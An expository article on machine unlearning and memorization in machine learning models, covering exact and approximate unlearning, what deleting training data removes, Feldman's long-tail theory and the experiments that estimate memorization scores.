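# What deleting training data removes from an AI model: memorized content and generalized knowledge

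## What deleting training data does to a model

A machine learning model learns from a collection of examples called its training set. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the training set consists of text such as web pages, books, news reports and computer code. Training makes many small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that determine what it outputs for a given input. Each adjustment makes the model a little better at predicting the next word of some document. Once training ends, the model can no longer access the documents, so it answers using only its parameters.

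That makes a document hard to remove. A database keeps each record in a known place, so an operator can delete one and leave the rest alone. In a model, every training document has slightly shifted a great many parameters. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from this difference and explains that nobody can find the piece of a model that holds one training example and cut it out. A developer can, however, delete the document from the training set, which is only a list of files, and train a new model on the rest. This is called retraining from scratch. It is slow and, for the largest models, often prohibitively expensive, since the developer throws away all the earlier training. But it works, because a document that was not in the new model's training set cannot have affected its parameters.

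*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) uses D for the whole training set, F for the deleted set, and R for the rest of D. The retrained model is one trained from scratch on R alone.

Researchers first wanted deletion to protect privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and in force since 2018, gives people a right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten". *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists grounds including that the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, that the person has withdrawn consent and no other lawful basis exists, and that the processing was unlawful. What the right requires is clear enough for a customer file, but much less clear for a model that learned from that file and thousands of other people's. Lawyers still dispute whether the right applies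 to trained models at all, and Bogen and colleagues think that requiring a developer to destroy a whole model at one person's request would be an extreme reading of the law. Retraining for every request would cost too much, even if developers handled requests in batches, so researchers looked for cheaper ways to get the same result. This field became known as machine unlearning. Bogen and colleagues counted 810 papers on it by 4 December 2024, more than half of them from that year.

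The retrained model became the standard of success because the method originated in privacy. A person who withdraws consent wants their own record out of the training process. If a model can still infer something about them from other people's lawfully used data, that may not breach the request. Safety researchers adopted both the method and its standard, but someone who deletes documents about dangerous pathogens has a different aim. They care about what knowledge the model has, and hardly at all about which documents it came from.

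### Exact and approximate unlearning

An unlearning procedure takes a trained model and a deleted set F and returns an updated model. The procedure is exact if the updated model has the same probability distribution as the retrained model. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters and there is no single correct model to match.

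The best-known exact method comes from *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019). The developer splits the training set into shards and trains a model on each one independently. To answer a question, the system runs it through every model and combines the answers. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves the model's parameters before each addition. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it, starting from the last save before that example was added. With 20 equal shards, one deletion takes at most about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining run. The method saves less when the deleted examples are scattered across many shards, and it can't be applied to a model that has already gone through ordinary training, because the shards and slices have to be set up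 beforehand.

Approximate unlearning relaxes the demand from "the same distribution" to "a close one". A common version borrows its measure of closeness from differential privacy, a theory of how much any one person's data can affect a published result. For every set S of possible models, it requires

Pr[updated model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. The numbers ε and δ set the tolerance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so an outcome that has a probability of 0.50 for the retrained model has at most 0.55 for the updated one. At zero tolerance the definition becomes the exact one again.

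Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, proved such a guarantee for a family of simple linear models and called it certified removal. Proofs for neural networks are scarcer. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) reports that they exist only where the developer alters the training process or the optimization meets special conditions, and that most current work tests closeness to the retrained model by experiment. Many methods called "unlearning" do not aim for that closeness. They train a language model to refuse certain questions or make certain answers less probable, while the documents' influence may remain in the parameters. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for procedures that aim for closeness to the retrained model and call the others suppression, editing or alignment.

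### Removed and surviving knowledge

The retrained model never saw the deleted set, but it may still know what the deleted set said. A simple calculation separates the two effects of deletion. Take a question q about the content of F. Let p(D) be the chance that a model trained on D answers q correctly, p(R) the same chance for the retrained model, and g the chance of getting q right by guessing. Then

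p(D) − g = [p(D) − p(R)] + [p(R) − g].

The left side is the original model's total knowledge about q beyond guesswork. The first bracket on the right is the part that deletion removes, and the second is the part that remains.

The effect of deletion can vary widely, as two hypothetical cases show. In both, the developer completely removes one document from the training set and retrains the model without it. In the first case, the document contains a password, a random string that occurs nowhere else, and the original model reproduces it with probability 0.95. The retrained model has no information about the password, so the probability falls to 0 and deletion has removed the full 0.95. In the second case, the document describes a chemical reaction that is in every introductory textbook. The original model answers a question about the reaction correctly with probability 0.95. The retrained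 model, whose training data still includes the textbooks, does so with probability 0.93, so deletion has removed 0.02. If the question is open-ended and can't be answered by guessing, the surviving knowledge is 0.93. If it is multiple choice with four options, the probability of guessing correctly, g, is 0.25, and the surviving knowledge is 0.68.

Deleting a document can remove a model's ability to answer some questions about its contents but not others. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 120 invented professors, with 20 facts about each, described in five documents written in different styles. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 professors of its own. The team trained one copy of Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open language model, on all five documents and another copy on four, then scored their answers out of 100 by overlap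 with the correct answer. Leaving out the fifth document lowered the score on questions about its own professors from 83.8 to 5.2, while the score on questions about the shared professors went from 98.6 to 98.3. Both copies started from the same pretrained model, so this was a small retraining exercise, and the four remaining documents repeated every shared fact in full, which is a lot of repetition. Still, the test shows that the effects described in the two invented cases above can be measured.

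In the same experiment, Jeung and colleagues applied nine approximate methods to the model trained on all five documents. The methods left in much of the knowledge that deletion would have removed. Scores on professors who appeared only in the missing document fell only to between 24.3 and 55.1, compared with 5.2 for the retrained model. The methods also damaged knowledge that deletion would have spared, as scores on the shared professors fell to between 33.5 and 74.0, compared with 98.3 for the retrained model.

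A model can also reproduce deleted information when no other copy of it remains in the training data. The experiments in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. A model trained on all the authors revealed facts about the ones marked for deletion in 98.25% of its answers to direct questions. A model that had never trained on those authors still did so in 23.75%. When asked whether a writer named Aysha Al-Hashim had ever worked outside her usual genre, this second model correctly replied that she had tried historical fiction. The paper's explanation is that the fictitious authors resemble one another, so a model that has learned about the retained ones can guess some facts about the others.

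Some of that 23.75% is probably guesswork. Another reply listed as an example of leaked knowledge says that Baku's rich history and lively atmosphere inspired a novelist born there, which almost any language model could have written from the question alone. The scoring rules were meant to exclude such answers, but another language model applied them, apparently leniently. This is the reason for subtracting g before calling anything surviving knowledge.

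A deletion certificate, meaning a proof or an audit that an updated model is close enough to the retrained one, therefore limits only the distance between the two models and doesn't measure the knowledge in either. In the invented cases, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the inequality above limits the updated model's chance of giving the correct password to 1.105 times 0, which is 0, so the certificate guarantees that the password is gone. For the textbook reaction, the exchanged inequality requires a chance of at least 0.93 divided by 1.105, or about 0.84, so the updated model must still be able to describe the reaction, and a method that wiped out the chemistry would fail the audit.

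Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that if the retained data contains the information, a correctly unlearned model should be able to answer from it, and that anyone who wants the model to stay silent on the subject is asking for a policy on outputs. The same rule can also require removing more than memorized content. In their example, a company trains its model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to unlearn them. If the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, and a model retrained without them lacks that improvement, then unlearning has to remove the improvement as well as the model's ability to recite the solutions.

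### Observed and latent information

Bogen and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of the data. They call information observed if the developer presented it to the model during training, as with the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". Information is latent if no training example contains it but someone can still extract it from the trained model because of patterns the model learned. In their simple example, the training data states that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia. Those two facts are observed, while the fact that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday is latent. More complicated latent information includes what they call higher-order concepts, such as gravity, an artistic style or the ability to reason mathematically.

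Removal acts on observed information. A developer can search a training set for Susan's number and delete every line that contains it, but can't do the same for the fact about Carlos, because no line contains that fact. Deletion may still affect latent information indirectly. For example, removing every mention of where Susan lives takes away one premise of the inference about Carlos. But Bogen and colleagues hold that nobody understands the relation between the two kinds of information well enough to guarantee such an effect. For this reason they keep "gold standard", the usual description of retraining from scratch, in quotation marks.

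They then argue that removing data does not guarantee that a model won't produce similar outputs. Models are useful because they generalize, producing correct or plausible text that was not in the training set. The retained data still contains plenty that resembles what the developer deleted, so a retrained model may generate something very like the deleted content without having seen it. In their example, a developer deletes every document that contains a certain phone number. The retrained model still learns from other documents what phone numbers look like, so it may generate that same number.

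This is right as a point about guarantees, but the phone number is weak evidence that knowledge survives deletion. A model that generates plausible digits will almost never produce a given number, and when it does, nothing links the number to its owner. In the terms of the split, p(R) is then no higher than g, so deletion has worked. The other cases are stronger evidence. A model that has learned from many patients can infer one person's likely state of health from details that a user types in, even though that person's own records are gone. A high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and deleting all of high-school chemistry to prevent this would remove far more than intended. An image model can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse even though its developers left out the copyrighted pictures. In these cases, the answer follows from, or is visible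 in, material that the developer had good reason to keep.

Unlearning gets harder as the target gets broader. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that unlearning was well defined when it meant removing one data point from a tidy dataset, but not once people asked to remove whole topics. A model may know much of the plot of Harry Potter without having trained on the books, because encyclopedia articles and reviews retell it. Deleting the novels from the training data would remove long verbatim passages, which few other pages reproduce, but the model would still know most of the story.

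The surviving plot is observed information, stated outright in documents that nobody deleted, while the fact about Carlos is latent and has to be inferred. Both keep p(R) up, but neither shows in the deleted documents. A developer who reads only those documents cannot tell whether removing them will resemble the password case or the textbook reaction case, because that depends on the rest of the training set and what a model can infer from it.

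## Why models memorize rare examples

Whether deleting an example removes what the model learned from it, as with the password, or leaves it in place, as with the textbook reaction, depends largely on how many other training examples teach the same thing. In most large datasets, a few kinds of example are very common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Deletion should remove the most when the example is rare, because few others teach the same thing.

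The main theory of what models do with the long tail comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019). Feldman proposes that on long-tailed data, a model has to memorize rare examples to be as accurate as possible. The theory began as an attempt to explain why image classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture, typically label 95 to 100% of their training pictures correctly but often only 50 to 80% of new ones. Large datasets always contain some mislabelled or bizarre pictures, and a model can only match their labels by memorizing them. Neural networks have ample capacity to do this, reaching over 90% accuracy on the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even when the labels are completely random. Classical learning theory treats such fitting as a fault and recommends penalties to prevent it, yet the most accurate models fitted nearly all their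 training data.

### Subpopulations and singletons

The theory treats data as a mixture of N subpopulations, groups of similar examples that share a label. Close-ups of one bird species might form one subpopulation and distant shots of another species might form a second, both with the label "bird". The groups need not match categories that a person would name. Each has a frequency α, the probability that a randomly drawn example belongs to it, and the training set consists of n random draws. The learning algorithm starts with at most rough information about how the frequencies are distributed, and none about which subpopulations are common. For many subpopulations, it also can't reliably predict the label without a training example from that subpopulation.

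In a sample from a long-tailed mixture, some subpopulations appear many times, some never, and some exactly once. The only example from a subpopulation is called a singleton. If the subpopulation's frequency is around 1/n, new data will probably include more examples of it, and learning the singleton's label improves accuracy by about 1/n. If the frequency is far below 1/n, the singleton is an outlier. Similar examples will almost never appear again, so learning its label does not improve accuracy. The training set contains one example in either case, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from the data.

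A small invented dataset, based on a mixture that Feldman discusses, shows why memorizing everything is the best policy. Suppose there are two labels and 1,000 training examples. Half of all data comes from 500 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a thousand each, and the other half comes from 500,000 outlier subpopulations with a frequency of one in a million each. The training set will contain about 184 singletons (examples that are the only one from their subpopulation) from the first half and about 500 from the second. An algorithm that could identify the outliers could ignore those 500 and guess their labels, and it would lose only 0.025 percentage points of accuracy. An algorithm that can't identify them does better to memorize all 684 singletons, because ignoring them all would reduce accuracy by about 9 points, almost entirely because of the 184 from the first half.

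The argument also applies to mislabelled examples. A model still does best to fit a singleton's label if that label is more likely to be right than any other, although some of the labels it learns this way will be wrong. When a subpopulation has many examples, the model can learn the right label from the others, so memorizing a wrong one is unnecessary and may reduce accuracy.

### A definition of memorization

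Feldman also gave the word "memorization" a precise meaning:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i]

Here A is the training algorithm, S is the training set (D in the notation of the previous section), xᵢ is the i-th example, yᵢ is its label, and h is the model that training produces. The probabilities are over the randomness of training. A label counts as memorized if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

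This is the same quantity as p(D) − p(R), the part of a model's knowledge that deletion removes, in the special case where the deleted set is a single example and the question is that example's own label. The split from the previous section then becomes

p(D) − g = mem(A, S, i) + [p(R) − g].

An unusual photograph that the model can label only because it trained on that photograph is like the password, and has a high score. An ordinary photograph of a sparrow is like the textbook reaction. The model labels it correctly, but its score is low because the model can learn the label from other examples.

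Feldman proved that the average memorization score, over random training sets, equals the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. If a classifier gets 100% on its training pictures and 80% on new pictures, deleting a randomly chosen training picture and retraining lowers the chance of labelling that picture correctly by about 0.20 on average. The drop may be zero for most pictures and close to 1 for a minority.

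Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of work on memorization, describe the score as self-influence, the effect of an example on the model's performance on that same example. They note that any measure of performance can replace the probability of a correct label, so the definition can also apply to models that generate text or images. They also distinguish memorization from overfitting, in which further training makes a model worse on new data, whereas memorizing a rare example can make it better.

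### The cost of leaving singletons unfitted

The central theorem puts a price on not memorizing. In its simplest form,

expected error of A ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that A gets wrong).

The lowest achievable error is the best that any algorithm could do with the same number of examples, so the last term measures only the extra error that comes from failing to fit singletons. The price of each one is

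τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where E is an average over the frequencies that a subpopulation may have. The formula is easier to read in terms of how singletons arise. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). The denominator contains this probability without the constant n, and the numerator multiplies it by α once more. The ratio is thus the average frequency of subpopulations that appear exactly once. Put another way, τ₁ is the probability that the next new example comes from the same subpopulation as a given singleton. In the invented dataset, it averages 184 frequencies of one in a thousand with 500 frequencies of one in a million, which gives about 0.00027.

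The proof depends on the assumption that a subpopulation's label is independent of its frequency. The only evidence of how common a subpopulation is, then, is the number of times it appeared in the training set. Every singleton has the same expected frequency, so a mistake on any of them adds τ₁ to the expected error, whichever algorithm makes it. The best algorithm fits every training example and predicts the most probable label for everything else. The full theorem adds similar terms for subpopulations that appeared twice, three times and so on.

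Feldman works out the numbers for a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. An algorithm that got all the singletons wrong would lose 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points of accuracy. With ten equally common labels, guessing is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the loss to about 7 points. Ignoring singletons therefore raises the error from the lowest achievable level of about 15% to about 22%. With only two labels, guessing is right more often, and ignoring singletons adds about 4 points to a lowest achievable error of 8.5%.

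The unavoidable 15% comes from subpopulations that never appeared in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains Alan Turing's rule for estimating how common they are. The probability that the next draw is something new roughly equals the share of the sample made up of singletons, which are items that appeared only once. That share is 17% here, so about 17% of new examples belong to subpopulations the model has never seen. The model guesses wrong on nine in ten of these, which gives the 15%.

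All this requires many subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman also proved that if every subpopulation has a frequency either well above 1/n or at most 1/(2n²), an algorithm can ignore every singleton and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. This holds even if singletons make up much of the training set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, accordingly states that the theory assumes rare subpopulations make up a significant part of the data, for example 5 to 10%. In image collections annotated in enough detail to check, the frequencies do have long tails.

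Some indirect evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits the effect of any single example and therefore limits memorization. In results that Feldman cites, training the same models privately lowered their accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The examples that private models get wrong are mostly outliers and atypical cases, as the theory predicts. But private training also adds noise, so reduced memorization may not explain the whole drop. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory more directly on photographs in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks.

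### Deletion in a long-tailed dataset

Two photographs are almost never identical, so learning the label of one photograph is useful only if it changes what the model predicts for similar ones. Feldman calls this link between predictions coupling and describes its strength with a number λ from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, the model treats a singleton and the rest of its subpopulation alike. A lower λ proportionally reduces the error added by not fitting a singleton. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example has strong coupling if each subpopulation is compact and far from the others. Feldman proved that certain linear classifiers also have strong coupling, and argued that neural networks probably do.

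With strong coupling, a model retrained without a singleton has to guess about the entire subpopulation. If a subpopulation has 50 training examples, deleting one changes almost nothing, because the other 49 establish the same label. A developer who wants to remove the knowledge has to find and delete all 50. The password from the previous section is an extreme case of a singleton. Nothing else resembles it, so deleting it affects only the password itself.

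In the Zipf example, deleting one randomly chosen training example removes an ability about 17% of the time. Deleting a random half of the 50,000 examples would increase the share of new examples that come from unfamiliar subpopulations only from about 17% to about 23%. Deleting far fewer examples can affect a particular piece of knowledge much more if they include every example of it.

The effect of deleting an example also depends on how densely the data covers a subject. Feldman's figures for 50,000 examples spread over 5,000 subpopulations imply that only about 2% of examples are singletons, meaning the only example of their subpopulation. A random deletion would therefore remove a singleton about one time in fifty. With 25,000 subpopulations, it would do so about one time in eight. A subject that many people write about should be harder to remove document by document than one with a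 few specialist papers on each topic.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of what a model loses when a rare example is deleted. In the Zipf example with ten labels, deleting one singleton leaves the model guessing on questions about that subpopulation, which it previously answered correctly. Overall accuracy falls by only about 0.0008 percentage points, too little for any benchmark to detect.

### Memorizing irrelevant details

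Feldman's theorem concerns labels, but language models also retain the content of their training examples. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) cites an estimate that an attack could extract at least 0.852% of the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2023. The extractable text included personal addresses, which are of little use for predicting other text. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) asks whether a model might need to store such details anyway.

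Brown and colleagues constructed tasks in which every algorithm with nearly optimal accuracy has to retain a constant fraction of all the information in its training set, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. They measured memorization as the number of bits an observer could learn from the trained model about the particular examples in its training set, if the observer already knew the exact process that generates the data but had not seen that set. General knowledge of the subject doesn't count, because the observer already has it.

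One of these tasks is a simplified version of predicting text. Each subpopulation has its own hidden string of d random bits. A training example gives the subpopulation's number and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, and the model has to predict the next bit. If a subpopulation has only one training example, any bit in that example might be the answer to a later question, so the model can't safely discard any of them. For a single subpopulation and noiseless data, the model has to retain at least

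(d + 1)/2 × (1 − H(2ε))

bits, where ε is how far its error rate is above the optimum and H is the binary entropy function, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a string of 1,000 bits and an ε of 0.01, this comes to about 430 bits out of the roughly 500 that an average example contains. In the noisy version of the task, some of the bits in the example are errors, and the model has to store those as well.

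Brown and colleagues' other main task resembles image labelling. Each subpopulation has a few fixed features and the rest vary randomly, as photographs of one species share its markings but not the background. Many examples show which features are fixed, but a single example (a singleton) doesn't, so an accurate model has to store nearly all of it. They trained simple classifiers on artificial data of this type and, by querying the finished models, recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average.

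Deleting a rare document and retraining removes its incidental details, such as an address or an unusual phrase, along with its main content, because those details usually have no other source. When a subpopulation has many examples, storing the details of any one of them helps a model less. In a mixture of equally common subpopulations, if there are as many examples as subpopulations, about 37% of examples are the only one from their subpopulation. Doubling the number of examples reduces that share to about 14%, and with enough data such examples disappear.

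Feldman and colleagues studied how the amount a model must memorize depends on the number of related examples. In their problem, the examples in a subpopulation scatter around a centre in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with d dimensions. An accurate model has to memorize on the order of d bits of irrelevant detail if it has one example from the subpopulation, and on the order of d/k bits in total if it has k. With ten examples, the total minimum falls to about a tenth of the one-example minimum, and the average per example to at most about a hundredth. In the image-like task of Brown and colleagues, the minimum falls even faster, by a factor of four with each additional example. Rare and common documents therefore have no sharp boundary between them, and the amount a model must store about any one document declines steadily as related documents accumulate.

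### From classification to language models

Language models don't strictly fit the theory's assumptions. The assumption that examples have labels is the easiest to adapt because, as Feldman and colleagues note, a language model is also a classifier, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. It also represents passages with similar meanings as nearby points, which form clusters much like subpopulations.

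But a document can be the only source for some of its facts and one of many sources for others, as in the experiment by Jeung and colleagues, so for text it makes more sense to count facts than documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* does roughly this for arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which can't be inferred from a pattern. It defines a singleton as a prompt that appears exactly once in the training data with an answer, and uses the share of singletons to derive a minimum rate of false answers. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested a related bound and found that its coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data, so they relied only on the qualitative relationship. Similarly, the 7 points in the Zipf example illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what any real model would lose.

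A harder problem is that Brown and colleagues' proofs assume subpopulations teach nothing about one another. They call this a significant simplification for language and images, though they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it. If related material lets a model predict a singleton's answer, as happened with some of the fictitious authors in the TOFU test, the model has less to memorize and deletion removes less. Memorized rare examples may also combine to help with new cases, as *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes. Deleting a singleton can therefore at most reduce the model to guessing, and with real text the effect will often be smaller.

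The theory also assumes that training examples are drawn independently, but the web contains many copies of the same text. If a thousand sites reproduce a poem, a model may recite it perfectly, yet each copy's memorization score is close to zero because the other 999 remain when one is deleted. Usynin and colleagues report an argument that giving copied text low scores makes the measure well suited to finding rare examples. It also means that a model's ability to recite a text is not evidence of memorization in Feldman's sense. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work suggesting that models can piece together a memorized passage from several partly overlapping ones. A search for exact duplicates could therefore classify a passage as unique even though the model has in effect seen it many times.

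Finally, the theory does not account for the order of training. Its ideal algorithm uses the whole dataset at once, but a language model processes text in sequence, and later updates can undo earlier ones. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied this process in Pythia, a family of open language models. They found that updates from other text counteract the memorization of duplicated passages and cause forgetting, which explains why those passages need so many repetitions. Rare passages were less affected. Still, a real model may fail to learn a singleton that it would have been best to memorize, and deleting that singleton would then remove nothing from the model.

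### Memorization beyond what accuracy requires

The theorems establish the minimum a model has to memorize, but Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, found that some image generators memorize more. They studied diffusion models, which learn to create images by removing noise step by step, and adapted Feldman's theorem to each level of noise. Subpopulations remain distinct when there is little noise, and rare ones still matter, but heavy noise blends them together, so the long tail disappears and τ₁ shrinks. An accurate model should therefore need to memorize an image's fine detail but not its overall structure.

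Shah and colleagues then trained the high-noise stage only on images they had already added noise to. With 300 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ordinary training produced near-copies of a training image 57% of the time. Their method reduced this to 10% and slightly improved image quality. With 3,000 images, ordinary training produced near-copies only 0.08% of the time, and the method made little difference. So how much deleting an image removes depends partly on how rare the image is and partly on how the developer trained the model.

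*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) disputes the link between memorization and accuracy. It measures memorization by how well a network can predict labels assigned to its training pictures at random. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, this measure did not correlate with Feldman's scores, and the paper concludes that reducing memorization and improving generalization are not directly linked. But Feldman's theory concerns true labels that help with other pictures, and random labels can't help because they have no connection to a picture's content. The random-label measure shows how much a network can store about a picture, but finding out what deleting the picture would remove still requires comparing models trained with and without it, as Feldman's score does.

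## How much a single training example contributes

The direct way to measure memorization is to delete one example, retrain the model and check whether it still gets that example right. This has to be repeated many times, because training involves chance and Feldman's score is a difference between two probabilities. Estimating a probability with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, or about 100 for σ = 0.1. Doing this for every image in a dataset of 50,000 would take about 5 million runs. Feldman and Zhang, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to score every image with a few thousand runs.

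### Estimating memorization from random subsets

They drew random subsets that each contained 70% of the training images, and trained one model on each subset. Any particular image lands in about 70% of the subsets and is absent from the rest. The estimate of its score is

(share of models trained with the image that label it correctly) − (share of models trained without it that label it correctly).

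Every model provides evidence about every image at once, so the number of runs no longer grows with the size of the dataset. Larger subsets would resemble the full training set more closely, but fewer models would then lack any given image. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their error bound is roughly

mean squared error ≤ 1/(0.3t) + 1/(0.7t),

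where t is the number of models. The typical error is thus at most about 0.05 with 2,000 models and 0.035 with 4,000.

The estimate differs slightly from the original score, which matters when an example has copies in the training set. Suppose a photograph has one exact duplicate there. Deleting the photograph alone changes nothing, so its score by Feldman's definition is 0. In the subsampling experiment, however, the duplicate is also missing from about 30% of the models trained without the photograph. If those models all get the photograph wrong and the others get it right, the estimate is 0.3. An estimated score therefore partly reflects the effect of deleting similar examples too.

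The same models can also be used to estimate a training image's influence on a test image, which is the difference in accuracy on the test image between models trained with the training image and models trained without it.

### Memorized photographs and the images they help with

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had estimated memorization scores of at least 0.3. Images with scores near 0 were typical views of their subject, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the images that scored at least 0.3 and retraining lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing an equally large random selection. The difference is small, but the memorized group includes mislabelled images, whose removal should not lower accuracy.

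Feldman's theory also predicts that if a memorized image is the only training example of its subpopulation, it will greatly improve accuracy on a few similar new images, and that accuracy on those images will depend on it alone. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of labelling the test image correctly by at least 0.15.

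| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images affected | Share of all test images | Affected by a single training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

These pairs were the first direct support for the theory. Nearly nine in ten of the affected ImageNet test images depended this strongly on only one training image. MNIST has few pairs, as expected of a dataset with little variety and thousands of examples of each digit. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, so some of the strongest pairs are artefacts. But over 80% of the pairs were below 0.4, and most of these showed similar-looking subjects from unrelated photographs.

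Feldman and Zhang then deleted the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained the model 100 times. Accuracy on the test images in those pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.54 percentage points, and these images accounted for 2.38 of those points, so accuracy on the other test images barely changed. The retrained models still labelled the paired test images far more accurately than chance, which is 1% with 100 classes, presumably because they had learned from other images of the same class.

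Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster than full retraining. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its final layer, and retrained only that layer on the random subsets. With this method, only 38 images had scores of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The shortcut failed because the frozen layers had already learned from every image and represented the memorized ones much like other members of their class. A developer who deletes data and retrains only the last layer would therefore leave nearly all the memorization intact.

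### Counterfactual memorization in language models

A document has no single label to get right or wrong. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, replaced the label with a measure of performance M, the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it has the preceding text. Their definition is

mem(x) = E[M(model, x), trained with x] − E[M(model, x), trained without x],

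where E averages over random training subsets and over the randomness of training. They applied it to about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections: news articles (RealNews), general web pages (C4) and English Wikipedia. For each collection they trained 400 small models, with about 112 million parameters, on random quarters of the documents.

The highest scores went to text in unusual formats, such as an old news bulletin entirely in capital letters (0.65), a recipe for wonton soup (0.58) and pages that mix English with Arabic. News reports of particular events came next, such as a story about a Texas student's suspension (0.28). Pages that follow a template scored near the bottom. Reports on newly listed stock options, which differ only in the company and the figures, scored about 0.04. The most garbled documents also scored low, but this was because the models couldn't predict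 them even after training on them.

Feldman showed that the average score equals the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. The RealNews models correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in articles they had trained on and 31.1% in articles they had not, which implies an average score of about 0.165. Deleting an ordinary article would thus remove around a third of a model's correct predictions on that article. The model would still get the other two thirds right, although many of those tokens are predictable English and carry little of the article's content.

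These levels probably overstate what one document contributes to a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes over the data, although accuracy on new text began to decline after about five. Scores in this experiment rose with the number of passes, and large models usually train on most documents far fewer times.

A memorized article sometimes helped the models predict a different one. The largest influences were between near-identical copies on different websites, followed by separate reports of the same event. Most new articles were barely influenced by any single training document. Training documents with memorization scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence on new text than those with moderate scores, perhaps because many were low-quality text that didn't help predict other articles. In one pair of articles about the same turkey meat recall, the training article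 had a memorization score of 0.21 but an influence of only 0.036 on the other article, which contained much less detail.

Such studies have stayed small because training hundreds of models is expensive. Zhang and colleagues found that rankings of documents became stable only with about 100 to 200 models. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models, trained the same way on different random halves of the data, gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy. To estimate how well a model trained without a string would predict it, *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how well the existing model predicts unseen strings of similar frequency.

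### Text that a model can recite

Whether a model can recite a text is often a poor guide to what deletion would remove, as with the poem that a thousand sites reproduce. Among RealNews articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found that articles with more copies tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). Their method probably understates this effect. Each model trained on only a quarter of the articles, so when an article with a single copy was left out, the copy was usually left out too. Such an article would keep about three quarters of the score it would have had if it were unique.

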